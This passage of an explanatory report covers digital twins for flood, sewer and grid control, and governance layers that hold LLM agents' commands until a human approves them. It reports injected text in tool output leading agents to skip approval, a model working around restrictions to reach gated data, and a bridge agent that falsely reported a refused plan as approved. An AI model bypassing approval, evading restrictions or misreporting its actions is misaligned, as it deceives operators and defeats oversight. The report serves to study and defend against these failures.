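Meanwhile, the alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout started. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American grid reliability organisation, the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the software had failed. In that time three major lines sagged into trees and tripped. A screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has stopped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also blamed inadequate tree trimming and a poor understanding of the system, but with working tools, operators would have had a chance to act before the cascade.

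A twin should therefore display when it last ran successfully and how old each measurement is, and it should withdraw its recommendations once either passes a limit. A missing reading is easy to overlook if the software fills the gap with the last value it received. A level gauge that has failed at 2.1 m then looks like a tank that is holding steady. (Data that an attacker has falsified can look equally normal.)

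Drift is slower, and happens when the physical system changes but the model doesn't. Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* points out, for example, that tides and dredging reshape the floor of the Venice lagoon. In the invented storage tunnel described earlier, the twin gave the operator 100 minutes to approve early pumping, assuming the pumps could remove 3 m³ per second. Suppose the pumps have worn and now remove only 2.7 m³ per second. If they start at once, they clear 1.7 × 7,200 = 12,240 m³ before the storm, and the tunnel then gains 3.3 × 10,800 = 35,640 m³. It peaks at 43,400 m³, which leaves 6,600 m³ to spare. The time for approval falls to about 65 minutes. An operator who used the full 100 minutes still shown on the screen would spill 3,600 m³, even with a perfect rain forecast.

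Operators can detect drift by recording every prediction with its outcome and tracking the average error, but this can be slow. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 cm, the average of 16 of them still has a standard error of 2 cm, so it takes about 16 storms to establish that a model predicts 4 cm too low on average. Venice raised its barriers 20 times in their first three months and could collect such a record in a season or two. The Maeslant barrier closed automatically for one storm in 26 years, so its operators have to rely on tests and on comparing forecasts with ordinary tides. Drift can also come from the twin itself if its model keeps learning while in use, and Lam and colleagues warn that unexpected changes in such a model may go unnoticed.

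Acting on a twin's output can change the system it models. Mel reports that wind piles up considerably more water at one end of the Venice lagoon when all the inlets are closed than when they are open, so a model tuned on the open lagoon needs new tests. When the barriers are closed, gauges in the city also can't record the tide that would have arrived, so engineers have to calculate it from levels measured at sea.

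A model can also be accurate for years and then fail when conditions fall outside its calibration, the set of past events engineers used to tune it. In October 2018 a storm raised the water in Venice to 156 cm above the local reference level, and forecasters predicted it several days ahead. In November 2019 the water reached 189 cm, and all operational systems strongly underestimated it. Umgiesser and colleagues explain that the 2018 storm was a large weather system, which the models handle well, whereas a small cyclone near the coast added to the 2019 flood. An error of 10 to 20 km in the cyclone's path was enough to spoil the forecast. The accurate 2018 forecast was therefore poor evidence that the models could predict the 2019 flood, although a validation report would count both events as "extreme storms".

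Fast learned substitutes for slow models are especially prone to this problem. Umgiesser and colleagues report that statistical corrections, including neural networks, improved the Venice forecasts except during events unlike those in their data, when they often made the forecasts worse. What-if questions are a harder test than ordinary forecasts, and they matter more to an operator who is choosing between actions. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) examines how much extra surge would push the water at a gauge over its high-water mark. In one group of cases, adding up to 36.5 cm of surge pushed the water over the mark in 20 cases with a learned model and in 880 with a physics-based one. This doesn't establish which model is right, but it means an operator could get opposite advice about the same surge depending on which model the supplier had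 installed. A substitute needs testing against the slow model on the actions it will have to compare, as well as on past weather.

Finally, most city twins leave out how people behave. Marçal Russo, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Do urban digital twins need agents?*, argue that the digital twin inherited this gap from manufacturing, where it represented a physical product. Leaving out drivers' reactions can reverse the predicted effect of a traffic signal change. Suppose new timings raise a road's capacity from 900 to 1,000 vehicles an hour, and 880 vehicles use it now. A twin that keeps traffic fixed shows free flow. If 130 drivers then switch from a parallel street, 1,010 vehicles arrive each hour and a queue grows. Marçal Russo and colleagues propose agent-based models, which simulate individual people and how they react to each other and the city. These could in principle capture the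 switch, but the simulated drivers also need validating, which is harder than checking a pump against a flow meter. For a small timing change, making the change and counting the cars is probably better than simulating the drivers.

### Acting on a probability

Even a well-tested twin leaves some uncertainty, so operators need a rule for acting on it. Let $p$ be the chance of harm, $C$ the cost of acting and $L$ the loss that acting would avoid. Operators who do nothing face an average loss of $pL$. Those who act pay $C$ whether or not the harm would have come. Acting is cheaper on average when $C < pL$, or

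$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose the forecast water level is 5 cm below the flood threshold and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 cm. The threshold is then 5/8 = 0.625 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of flooding is about 27%. If acting costs 5% of the loss it prevents, the city should act even though the forecast level is below the threshold. Over 100 such days, acting every time costs as much as five floods, while never acting results in about 27 floods. About 73 of the 100 actions are unnecessary. A good decision rule therefore produces frequent false alarms when acting is cheap relative to the loss it prevents, and a city that punishes its operators for these alarms will have more floods.

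An operator who waits until the central forecast crosses the threshold is waiting for a 50% chance that the threshold will be crossed. That makes sense only if acting costs half as much as the loss it avoids.

The next table varies the standard deviation and the cost of acting, with the forecast still 5 cm below the threshold.

| Standard deviation | Chance of flooding | Acting costs 5% of the loss | Acting costs 20% | Acting costs 50% |
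|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 16% | Act | Wait | Wait |
| 8 cm | 27% | Act | Act | Wait |
| 12 cm | 34% | Act | Act | Wait |

At a cost of 5%, the decision is the same in all three rows, so the simulation is good enough to act on even though it can't predict whether the city will flood. Spending months narrowing the uncertainty would not change what the operator does. At 20%, the decision depends on whether the standard deviation is 5 or 8 cm, so measuring it is worthwhile.

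Engineers can convert the rule into a lower trigger in advance, so that operators don't have to calculate probabilities themselves. If acting costs 5% of the loss it would prevent and the forecast has a standard deviation of 8 cm, operators should act whenever the forecast is less than 1.645 × 8 ≈ 13 cm below the threshold. In a storm with a standard deviation of 12 cm, the margin grows to about 20 cm.

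The rule requires a probability distribution because the damage at the average water level differs from the average damage across all possible levels. *Forecasting* (2020), a wide-ranging review, illustrates how single-value forecasts fail using a river level with a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. If we add an 11 m dike to this example, the single forecast of 10 m implies no flooding, but there is a 42% chance that water goes over the dike, and the average overtopping, counting dry outcomes as zero, is about 1.5 m.

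The rule is weakest when the potential loss is far larger than the cost of acting. In the earlier flood gate example, a needless closure cost €5 million and a missed one €5 billion, so the gate should close at a chance of one in 1,000. With a standard deviation of 8 cm, the trigger would be 25 cm below the threshold, but this figure depends on the far end of the distribution, where there is hardly any data. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) is about long-term surge statistics, but the same problem applies to tomorrow's forecast, because a spread computed from one model leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. A generous margin is therefore easier to defend for such decisions than a precise probability.

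### Venice, 8 December 2020

Venice's MOSE barrier has 78 hinged gates on the seabed at the three inlets, and compressed air lifts them to close the lagoon. During its trial phase, operators were to raise it only if the forecast water level was above 130 cm. CNN (2020) reported that the forecast for 8 December was 125 cm and the gates stayed down, but the water reached 138 cm and flooded half the city.

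These numbers are close to those in the worked example. With a standard deviation of 8 cm, there was a 27% chance of exceeding 130 cm. Even with the 5 cm error of normal weather, which this was not, the chance was 16%. Leaving the gates down was the better choice only if a closure cost more than about a quarter of the damage it would prevent, or a sixth if the error was 5 cm.

The day before, experts from three institutes forecast a range of 120 to 130 cm for the next afternoon in the Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020). They warned that storms of this kind are hard to predict even at short notice and that levels above 130 cm could not be ruled out. The trigger could not account for such a warning. In a Times report reproduced in We are here Venice's *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (2020), the campaigner Jane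 Da Mosto blamed the barrier's managers and not the forecasters, and this evidence gives her some support. Eos puts the peak at 144 cm and the forecast error at about 5 cm, but 5 cm appears to be the gap between the forecast and the trigger. By CNN's figures, the error was 13 cm.

The delay before the gates could move made matters worse. ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reports that when the authorities realised the forecast was wrong, it was too late to raise them. A Reuters story in Daily Sabah (2020) says the barrier needed 48 hours' notice, while Umgiesser and colleagues describe a procedure that decides 4 to 6 hours before the event. If the longer figure is right for the trial phase, operators had to decide using a much less certain forecast than the one available on the day. Shortening the notice would then have given them a more certain forecast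 to act on, as a better weather model would, and could probably have been done sooner.

Six days earlier, the forecast had been too high. ANSA's *MOSE raised for 120 cm acqua alta in Venice* (2020) reports that the barrier was raised for a forecast tide of 130 cm, but the tide reached only 120 cm. The closure was unnecessary by the trial's threshold, but it was still a reasonable decision. Officials later lowered the trigger to a forecast of 120 cm, according to Espansione TV. If the aim is to keep out tides of 130 cm and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 8 cm, the new trigger means closing the barrier when the chance of such a tide is about 11%.

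Umgiesser and colleagues recommend tying the trigger to the probability of exceeding a given water level. Someone still has to choose that probability, and the port wants fewer closures while shopkeepers want none missed. Mel cites estimates that 30 cm of relative sea level rise would bring almost 100 closures a year, which would disrupt shipping and leave pollutants in the lagoon. The hundredth closure of a year does more harm than the first, so the trigger should rise as closures accumulate.

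### Can the twin check the AI's plan?

Many designers propose simulating an AI's plan in the twin before anyone carries it out, as in eGridGPT, the research system for grid control rooms. This works for one large class of mistakes. If a language model's plan would start a pump that is under repair, or include a switching step that overloads a line, a simulation with the right data will reveal the problem in seconds.

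The simulation check cannot detect errors in the twin itself. In the tunnel with worn pumps, an optimiser that uses the twin will produce a schedule with a predicted peak of 38,000 m³. Simulating that schedule in the same twin will give 38,000 m³ every time, because both calculations assume the pumps are not worn. Suppose, again for illustration, that ten plans in 100 are bad, six because of the planner's mistakes and four because of errors in the twin. A perfect simulation check would stop the first six but pass the other four, and the operator would see "simulation passed" beside each of them.

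Optimisation makes this worse, because an optimiser searches for plans that look good in the model, and some look good only because the model is wrong about them. If 100 plans are equally good and the model's cost estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of €1,000, the plan that looks best will on average look about €2,500 cheaper than it is. This gap grows as the optimiser tries more plans.

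Engineers can improve the check by testing the plan against a range of conditions instead of the twin's best estimate. They can rerun the schedule with pumps that are 10% weaker, a storm that arrives an hour early and 25% more rain, and reject it if the tunnel overflows in any plausible combination. These reruns would have exposed the shorter approval time. They need only extra computing time, which the fast learned models reduce, but they cover only the errors that someone thought to include.

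A second model can catch other errors if it differs from the first in the part that is wrong. Venice had several surge models in 2019, but all of them missed the flood because they depended on weather forecasts that misplaced the same small cyclone. The three institutes that advised the city in December 2020 also use the same program, SHYFEM, for their physics-based surge models. Agreement between such models is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models. A simple water balance that an engineer writes separately, using pump rates from a recent flow test, may be a better check on a sewer twin than another copy of the same detailed software.

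The most independent check is to carry out a small part of the plan and measure the result. If the tunnel has a water surface of 5,000 m², the twin predicts that the level will fall by 24 cm in the first ten minutes of pumping. If the pumps are worn, it falls by only 20.4 cm, and an ordinary gauge can detect the difference. The operator may not know whether the pumps are weak or the inflow is higher than estimated, but in both cases there is less time and spare volume than the twin shows. This check works for pumping and signal timings because staff can stop them after ten minutes. Staff cannot test a switching step this way when it would energise a line with a crew on it, so they have to check it using information from outside the model, beginning with a call to the crew.

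## How is an approval step built so that the AI cannot skip it?

Checking a plan is of little use after the software has sent the command. The simplest way to make an LLM agent wait is to write "ask the operator before changing anything" into its instructions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) accepts this for routine, low-stakes work, but not as the only safeguard where mistakes are serious. The model reads the instruction together with the rest of its input, including the operator's request and any text that a database returns. A false claim of authority, or a sentence hidden in a tool's output, can lead the agent to go ahead without asking.

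A language model only produces text. An ordinary program reads that text and makes the call that starts a pump, and engineers can write that program to block the call, so they don't have to rely on the model to follow instructions. A governance layer is software that sits between the AI and the twin or equipment, checks every proposed action and can block it. If the layer holds each command until it has a valid approval, it doesn't matter why the model proposed the command.

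Commercial agents use both methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026, including several that write software. Fifteen ask the user to approve individual operations, and 14 let users write rules. When the rules are in plain language, though, the agent interprets them, and Wang and colleagues think this is no better than relying on the agent's promise to behave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. These cases are a good reason to enforce the wait for approval outside the model.

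### A request to the Greek grid twin

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built such a layer for a twin of the Greek transmission grid. The twin models the grid as 46 lines between 35 connection points and takes in measurements of load and generation. An operator types a question, an LLM selects an analysis, and the twin runs it.

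Suppose the operator asks what would happen at 18:00 if a certain line went out of service. The model can reply only with a request to run one tool or with a final answer. Both must be in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The governance layer reads the reply as data and never runs it as code.

The layer first checks whether the requested tool is on a list of nine permitted tools. Two find and fetch data, two read notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. None of them opens a circuit breaker, so the model can't open one through this system, whatever it writes.

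Next, the layer checks the arguments (the details the model has filled in) against a description of what the tool accepts. It rejects an impossible date or an unknown data table before anything runs. It also catches repeated calls and counts every attempt towards a step budget, which is five by default. An agent that has used up its budget has to stop and answer. The budget doesn't limit time, so the system needs separate timeouts for tools that hang.

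Mylonas and colleagues require operator approval for any tool that can change the state of the system, send notifications or start an external process. Three tools need it, the two forecasts and the simulation of losing a line. When the model calls one of them, the layer suspends the call, issues an approval token and shows the operator what the model has proposed. The operator must confirm a separate prompt on the dashboard. Typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count, which is sensible because the model reads the chat and could mistake an unrelated "yes" for permission.

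The token is a code that is valid for one proposal only. The layer ties it to the user, the session, the tool and the exact arguments, so approval for an outage of one line can't authorise an outage of another, and a token from one operator's session doesn't work in a colleague's. When the operator confirms, the layer runs the call that the model proposed, so the model can't change the arguments between proposal and execution.

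Each token also works only once. If an operator clicks twice, two copies of the server may each handle one click, and both would run the call if they looked up the token before either had marked it as used. The Greek system prevents this by looking up the token and marking it as used in one indivisible operation, so the second click fails. Running a forecast twice would waste only a little computing time, but an approved command to lower a canal by 20 cm would lower it by 40 cm if it ran twice.

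Tokens expire after five minutes unless the system's operator chooses another period. The right period depends on how fast the physical system changes. In the invented storage tunnel described earlier, a five-minute token would limit the spare volume lost between proposal and approval to 600 m³. But if checking the plan properly takes eight minutes, the token will always expire first, and operators will learn to approve plans before they have finished checking them.

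Finally, the layer writes an audit record of every call, blocked request and approval, with the arguments, the outcome, the time taken and the raw result. The record also includes expired and rejected tokens. The layer logs the use of a token and the completion of the call as separate entries, so an investigator can find approved commands that never finished.

### How numbers reach the operator

A language model can misstate a figure even when the calculation was correct, so the Greek system does not let the model write figures. The power flow solver produces the results, and the governance layer reduces them to a short list of facts. Each fact has a label, value, unit, time and the name of the tool that produced it. For example, F1 might be "highest line loading, 87%, 18:00, outage simulation" (an invented value).

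The model then writes its answer using the labels, as in "the most heavily loaded line reaches F1", and the layer fills in the value. If the model writes a number itself or uses a label that doesn't exist, the layer withholds the whole answer and shows the operator a plain list of the results. In the main test, the layer withheld four of 331 answers.

The layer also never replaces a missing measurement with zero. If the solver fails to reach a solution, the layer reports the assessment as unavailable, not as "zero violations". If fewer than half of the expected readings are present, the operator gets a notice about incomplete data instead of an answer. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning when their alarm software failed in 2003.

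These measures show where a number came from, but not whether it answers the question. In 11 of 310 ordinary requests, the model chose the wrong data or arguments. When asked about wind power, for example, it fetched the solar forecast, so the operator saw a correct figure, labelled as solar, that didn't answer the question. The model also still writes the text around the figures, so the layer could not stop it from calling a dangerous loading harmless.

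### What the tests found

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks. Just over half were ordinary requests for data, network information and simulations. The others tested actions that need approval, malformed requests, missing data, failed services and deliberate attempts to mislead the system through its requests or its data. A script sent each task to the running system five times, which gave 590 runs. A scoring program then checked the audit record of each run against four rules:

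- only tools on the permitted list run;
- no request exceeds its step budget;
- no action with side effects runs without approval;
- every number in an answer comes from the twin's results or the checked arguments.

The system completed 93.7% of runs successfully and followed all four rules in every run. The attacks led the model to request unlisted tools 15 times, and the layer blocked each request. Most unsuccessful runs failed because the model made ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the wrong day's data.

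The researchers then ran all the tasks three times with each of four language models from different suppliers, for a total of 1,416 runs. Success rates ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, but no run broke the rules on tools, steps and approval, and no answer broke the rule on numbers. Making the models' output more random led to more wrong choices but no broken rules. This is consistent with the layer enforcing the rules regardless of the model, although tests on a fixed set of tasks can't rule out rare failures in live operation.

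When the researchers removed the layer and kept the same model, all 45 runs that required approval went ahead without it. Only 39% of the answers had numbers that the results supported. In 30 runs where the data was missing, the model made up values. This comparison shows that the model doesn't stop for approval on its own, but the study didn't test how often it would stop with an instruction to ask but no layer.

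The researchers also switched off the controls separately.

| Control switched off | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument checks | 36 malformed requests | 18 went through to execution |
| Permitted-tool list | 9 attempts to use unlisted tools | The layer let all 9 through |
| Approval step | 45 actions that need approval | All 45 ran without it |
| Step budget | 78 runs | 33 took more than five steps, one of them 14 |
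| Both controls on numbers | 132 runs | 9 answers had unsupported numbers |

When the list was off, the nine unlisted tools still did nothing, but only because they didn't exist. A harmless test tool that did exist ran. Switching off one of the first four controls removed only the protection it provided, and the other controls did not make up for the loss. If a utility switches off the approval step during maintenance and forgets to restore it, this design has no second barrier.

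The checks add little delay. The layer added 12 milliseconds to a request that took about two seconds, nearly all of which was spent running the language model. With eight users at once, it added 16 milliseconds. An operator who finds the system slow would not make it noticeably faster by turning off the checks.

Whether the system needs a language model is less clear. The researchers also tried the layer with a simple program that picks a tool by looking for known words in the request. It broke no rules either, and it completed 48 of the 50 ordinary one-step tasks, while the language model averaged 47 in the main test. The simple program failed all 12 two-step tasks because it could choose only one tool per request. It also benefited from the test's design, because the researchers generated the requests from templates, and real operators would phrase their questions in more ways than its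 vocabulary covers. Still, a control room that mostly needs single look-ups could begin with the simpler program.

### What the Greek tests leave open

In these tests, the script took the operator's place and accepted the model's proposals. The study therefore shows that the software waits for an answer, but it doesn't test whether people make good decisions. Mylonas and colleagues plan a study with operators that will test, among other things, whether they notice data from the wrong source.

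In three runs, the task was to simulate an outage of two lines, but the model proposed an outage of only one. The approval step worked as designed, holding the simulation until the script accepted it, but the result did not answer the original question. It could also be falsely reassuring, because a grid that survives the loss of one line may not survive the loss of two. An approval step guarantees that only approved actions run, but it relies on the approver to notice when a proposal leaves out part of the task.

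The actions that needed approval, one kind of simulation and two forecasts, were also low-risk because none of them switched real equipment. The argument checks were adequate for these actions, but they did not test whether a well-formed request was physically safe. In a system that controlled circuit breakers, the same checks could pass a request to open a line even if doing so would black out a town. Such a system would also need limits on the physical result.

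A system that blocks unsafe steps may still fail to finish a job safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports results in which a system caught up to 94% of individual unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. With physical equipment, blocking a step can itself create danger. Suppose a plan opens a gate into a basin and then starts the pump that empties the basin. If the layer lets the gate open but blocks the pump, the basin overflows. The two steps should therefore have one approval, and the layer should check both before it carries out the first.

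In other cases, strict checks help the agent finish the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that short fixed rules about a tool's arguments and the state of the database could raise the success rate, because they stopped an agent from silently corrupting records that it needed later. The Greek results were similar. The model chose the right tool for about 95% of ordinary requests with or without the layer, but it completed 92.5% of those requests with the layer and 47.3% without it. Nearly all the extra failures without the layer were answers with unsupported numbers.

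### When the approved action moves equipment

For a command to real equipment, the approval should also cover what the approver saw. The Greek token is tied to the tool and its arguments, but not to the measurements on the screen at the time. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record for any action that software can't undo. The record contains fingerprints of the plan and of the evidence the reviewer looked at, along with the version of the approval rules in force. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the reviewer edits the plan before accepting it, the approval covers only the edited version.

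Just before the action, a separate program compares this record with what the software is about to do and blocks the action if they differ. It also checks which route the software took through its workflow. A sewer agent, for example, might have a main route that asks the operator and a second route, for lost communications, that operates the pumps without asking. An approval on the main route doesn't count for the second, and a validator would reject the workflow in advance because the second route has no approval step.

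Bindschaedler and colleagues insist that a log can't enforce approval. A log entry may prove afterwards that somebody clicked "approve", but nothing checks it before the command goes out. Their evidence is fairly thin so far. They rebuilt such records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance, and their validator rejected artificial workflows in which they had planted faults. They did not test the design in a live approval process or with physical equipment.

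Even a perfect record of the evidence doesn't show whether the physical system has changed since the operator saw it. The layer should therefore take fresh readings just before it acts and check them against the conditions under which the approval lapses. If any of these is met, it should discard the approval and request a new one.

An approval step depends on who holds the credential that carries out the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an agent holding this credential can go ahead without a person's approval. Many coding agents can access the user's own credentials. In a sewer twin, only the governance layer should have an account that can write set points to SCADA, and the computer that runs the language model should connect to the control system only through that layer.

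Grid operators use a two-step command for critical switches, called select before operate. In IEC 61850, a communication standard for substations, the control room first selects the switch and then sends a second command to operate it. Software can't move such a switch just by writing the desired position to it, as WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model* explains. Under the standard's enhanced security, only the client that selected the switch can operate it, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. The selection works much like an approval token, since it applies to one object and one sender.

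Select-before-operate protects against a garbled or misdirected command, but it does not check whether a person or a program sent the select and operate commands. An agent with the right credentials could send a breaker two valid commands within a second, so a human approval step must be added.

The approval also has to come before the select command. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), which covers the DNP3 protocol for communicating with field equipment, explains that the field unit limits the time between the select and operate commands, and that the SCADA software stops polling the unit for readings during that interval. If the operator made the decision then, the control room would get no fresh readings from the unit while they decided. A better order is to get the approval, take fresh readings, select the switch, operate it and read back its position. If the reply to the operate command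 is lost, the software should check the switch before trying again.

### An agent that reported a false approval

Shinohara (2026), in *Auditable Closed-Loop AI Agents for Urban Bridge Digital Twins*, went further than the Greek system by giving an agent tools for retrieving records and proposing maintenance plans, but none for approving them. If the agent tries to approve a plan, it gets a permission error and the system records the attempt. A proposal becomes a decision only through a human approval step that the agent cannot access.

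Shinohara tested the agent on 18 tasks in SynthTown, an invented town with 50 bridges. A script introduced faults, such as a missing citation or a bridge that doesn't exist, with a probability of 30%. Without further checks, the agent gave unsafe answers in five of the 18 tasks. In one kind of fault, the system refused the agent's attempt to approve a plan, and the agent then reported that the plan had been approved. No decision had taken effect, but a manager who believed the report could have sent out a crew.

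The remedy was a second program that checks each statement against the stored records. It checks that the bridge and the cited evidence exist, that the evidence concerns that bridge, and that any statement about an approval matches the records. With it, unsafe answers fell from five to none, but the agent declined to answer in eight tasks instead of three. Letting the system repair simple errors, such as by looking up the correct citation, reduced the refusals to six. At least some of these were correct, since several tasks were requests for an approval or for a bridge that wasn't there.

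Zero out of 18 is weak evidence, because Shinohara designed the checks for the same kinds of fault that the script introduced. The false report is more useful, because it can happen with any approval step. The Greek layer controls the numbers in an answer but leaves the other words to the model, so it might let through a sentence that wrongly claims an approval. The simplest protection is to have the dashboard show each action's status directly from the audit record, next to the model's text.

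Shinohara's audit record is also better suited to slow decisions. It links an approved plan to the comparison that favoured it, the forecast behind that comparison, the observation that supported the forecast and the exact words in an inspection report. Someone who asks in eight years why work on a bridge had to wait can follow these links back to what the inspector wrote. A chronological list of calls and approvals is probably enough for a grid operator who wants to know what happened last night.

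A second part of the study used real records of 1,733 bridges in the Japanese city of Utsunomiya. It produced 500 summaries for review and a list of 108 inspections and patrols. The software ran in shadow mode, meaning that nobody acted on its output as part of the city's normal work. The pilot shows that the planning software can process a real city's records, but Shinohara didn't repeat the agent tests there, so it provides no further evidence on approval.

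### What the industry asks for

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry body with more than 200 members, published a set of requirements in February 2026. In van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, there are five:

- an operator can restore the full state in which an agent made a decision;
- the agent has no possible way to break critical limits;
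- something checks each proposal before it runs;
- a complete record exists of what the agent decided and why;
- one change to a rule reaches every agent.

The lead author works for XMPro, a software vendor, and the text gives its authors' opinions, not necessarily the Consortium's. It argues that these functions belong in digital twins and that this already works in hospitals, factories and power plants, but it names no installation and gives no results. The requirements are a sensible checklist for buyers, but they are not evidence that any product meets them.

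The Greek system checks proposals before they run and keeps a complete record of its calls, though the record doesn't fully explain why the model chose them. It has hard limits on which tools can run but none on the physical state of the grid, and the tests didn't cover restoring the full state behind an old decision. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley also put the checks inside the twin, whereas Mylonas and colleagues put them in front of it. A separate layer is safer for permission rules because a twin can't detect its own errors.

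The fifth requirement is the one that the academic studies neglect, because each of them tested a single assistant. Suppose a city has 50 agents, each with its own copy of the rules, and an update reaches each copy with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one agent keeps the old rule is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

If all 50 agents send their proposals through one shared layer, the city only has to change a rule once. But a mistake in that rule affects all 50 agents at once, so a second person should have to approve any change to the permitted-tool list or the approval rules.

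## Do human approvers catch the AI's mistakes?

Human approvers catch many of the AI's mistakes, but rarely almost all of them. In an air traffic experiment that closely resembled an approval step, people rejected 73% of the wrong advice, but they made more mistakes with wrong advice than with none. The tests of the Greek grid twin left open whether approvers catch the AI's mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Those tasks need more skill than the old job did, and the operator now gets less practice. The operator also has to monitor the automation, but people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display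 where almost nothing happens.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, the person can't check the decision in real time by working it out again. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An operator who approves a 12-hour schedule for seven pumps is in this position. Her argument implies that approval is weakest where the software is most useful, but experiments are needed to measure how weak it is.

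### Bias, boredom and too many alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Errors of commission occur when people follow wrong advice, such as a schedule that starts a pump under repair. Errors of omission occur when people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. An approval step can help only with errors of commission, because operators can't review an action the software never proposed, such as closing a gate.

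The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from running a power grid, but many approval screens also make rejection more work, since an operator can approve a plan with one click but must write a reason and prepare another plan to refuse it.

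Too many alarms make careful checking harder. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none of them did. Participants whose alarm list did not show which alarms were critical also reacted more slowly and opened more screens than they needed.

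False alarms have a slower effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which deals with imperfect alerts in aviation, explains that operators who get many false alarms may start to ignore the system, and that false alarms are more common when hazards are rare. Suppose a checking program flags 95% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. If 2 proposals in 200 are wrong, it raises about 12 flags, but only about 2 are justified, so an operator soon learns to expect a false alarm.

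When automation works well, the people overseeing it can become bored and lose skills. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) warns that automatic train operation shifts staff towards monitoring, exposing them to underload, fatigue and fading skills. But in a Dutch simulation for the same project, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automatic trains did not fit their existing software and procedures.

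### What happened when researchers gave operators advice

The clearest numbers come from simulated air traffic control. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, had 24 people, many of them psychology students, each judge 2,400 pairs of aircraft. The question was whether the two would come too close. For half the pairs, an aid recommended an answer, and it was wrong one time in ten. Participants were right in 89% of cases without the aid, 94% with correct advice and 73% with wrong advice. Overall accuracy with the aid was therefore

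$$0.9 \times 94\% + 0.1 \times 73\% \approx 92\%.$$

This is slightly better than the person alone (89%) or the aid alone (90%). The participants who gained most from good advice also tended to lose most from bad advice. Participants also took longer to answer correctly when the advice was wrong, averaging 2.5 seconds compared with 2.0 seconds on matching cases without advice.

These conditions made the approver's job easier in some ways. Participants knew that the aid made mistakes, received feedback after each wrong answer, and lost more of their bonus for accepting bad advice than for rejecting good advice. An operator whose software is wrong once in 100 proposals has less reason to expect an error, and may not learn of one for weeks.

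Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*) studied a rarer failure in a simulation where 192 people worked with automation that failed only once. One group had software that resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself. A second group also had a display that highlighted the conflicts. When the resolving software failed but the highlighting still worked, the second group missed the failure 8 percentage points less often than the first and noticed it 23.6 seconds sooner.

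When the highlighting failed as well, people missed the problem 15 points more often than those who had never had highlighting. Another group had only the highlighting and resolved conflicts by hand, and its miss rate was 42 points higher when the highlighting failed. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. This is a concern for any control room where staff mainly review what the software flags, as they may do with CAISO's outage requests.

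Asking operators whether they trust a tool won't show how they use it. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants trusted an aid less when it became unreliable, but they depended on it just as much and still performed better than without it. People can also reject good advice. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* describes experiments in which air traffic controllers rejected 25% of suggestions that were based on their own earlier solutions. The controllers mistakenly believed that the suggestions came from a computer. This may explain the rejections, but they may also have solved similar conflicts differently from one time to the next.

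*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of an AI recommender for power grids by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Operations engineering staff used the recommender on a standard model grid, and the researchers scored the cost and risk of the control actions each participant chose. Person and AI together scored better than the AI alone in 83% of scenarios, but they matched or beat the unaided person in only 57%. In this test, people improved the AI's plans more reliably than the AI improved theirs. The score measures the quality of actions, so it doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the staff caught.

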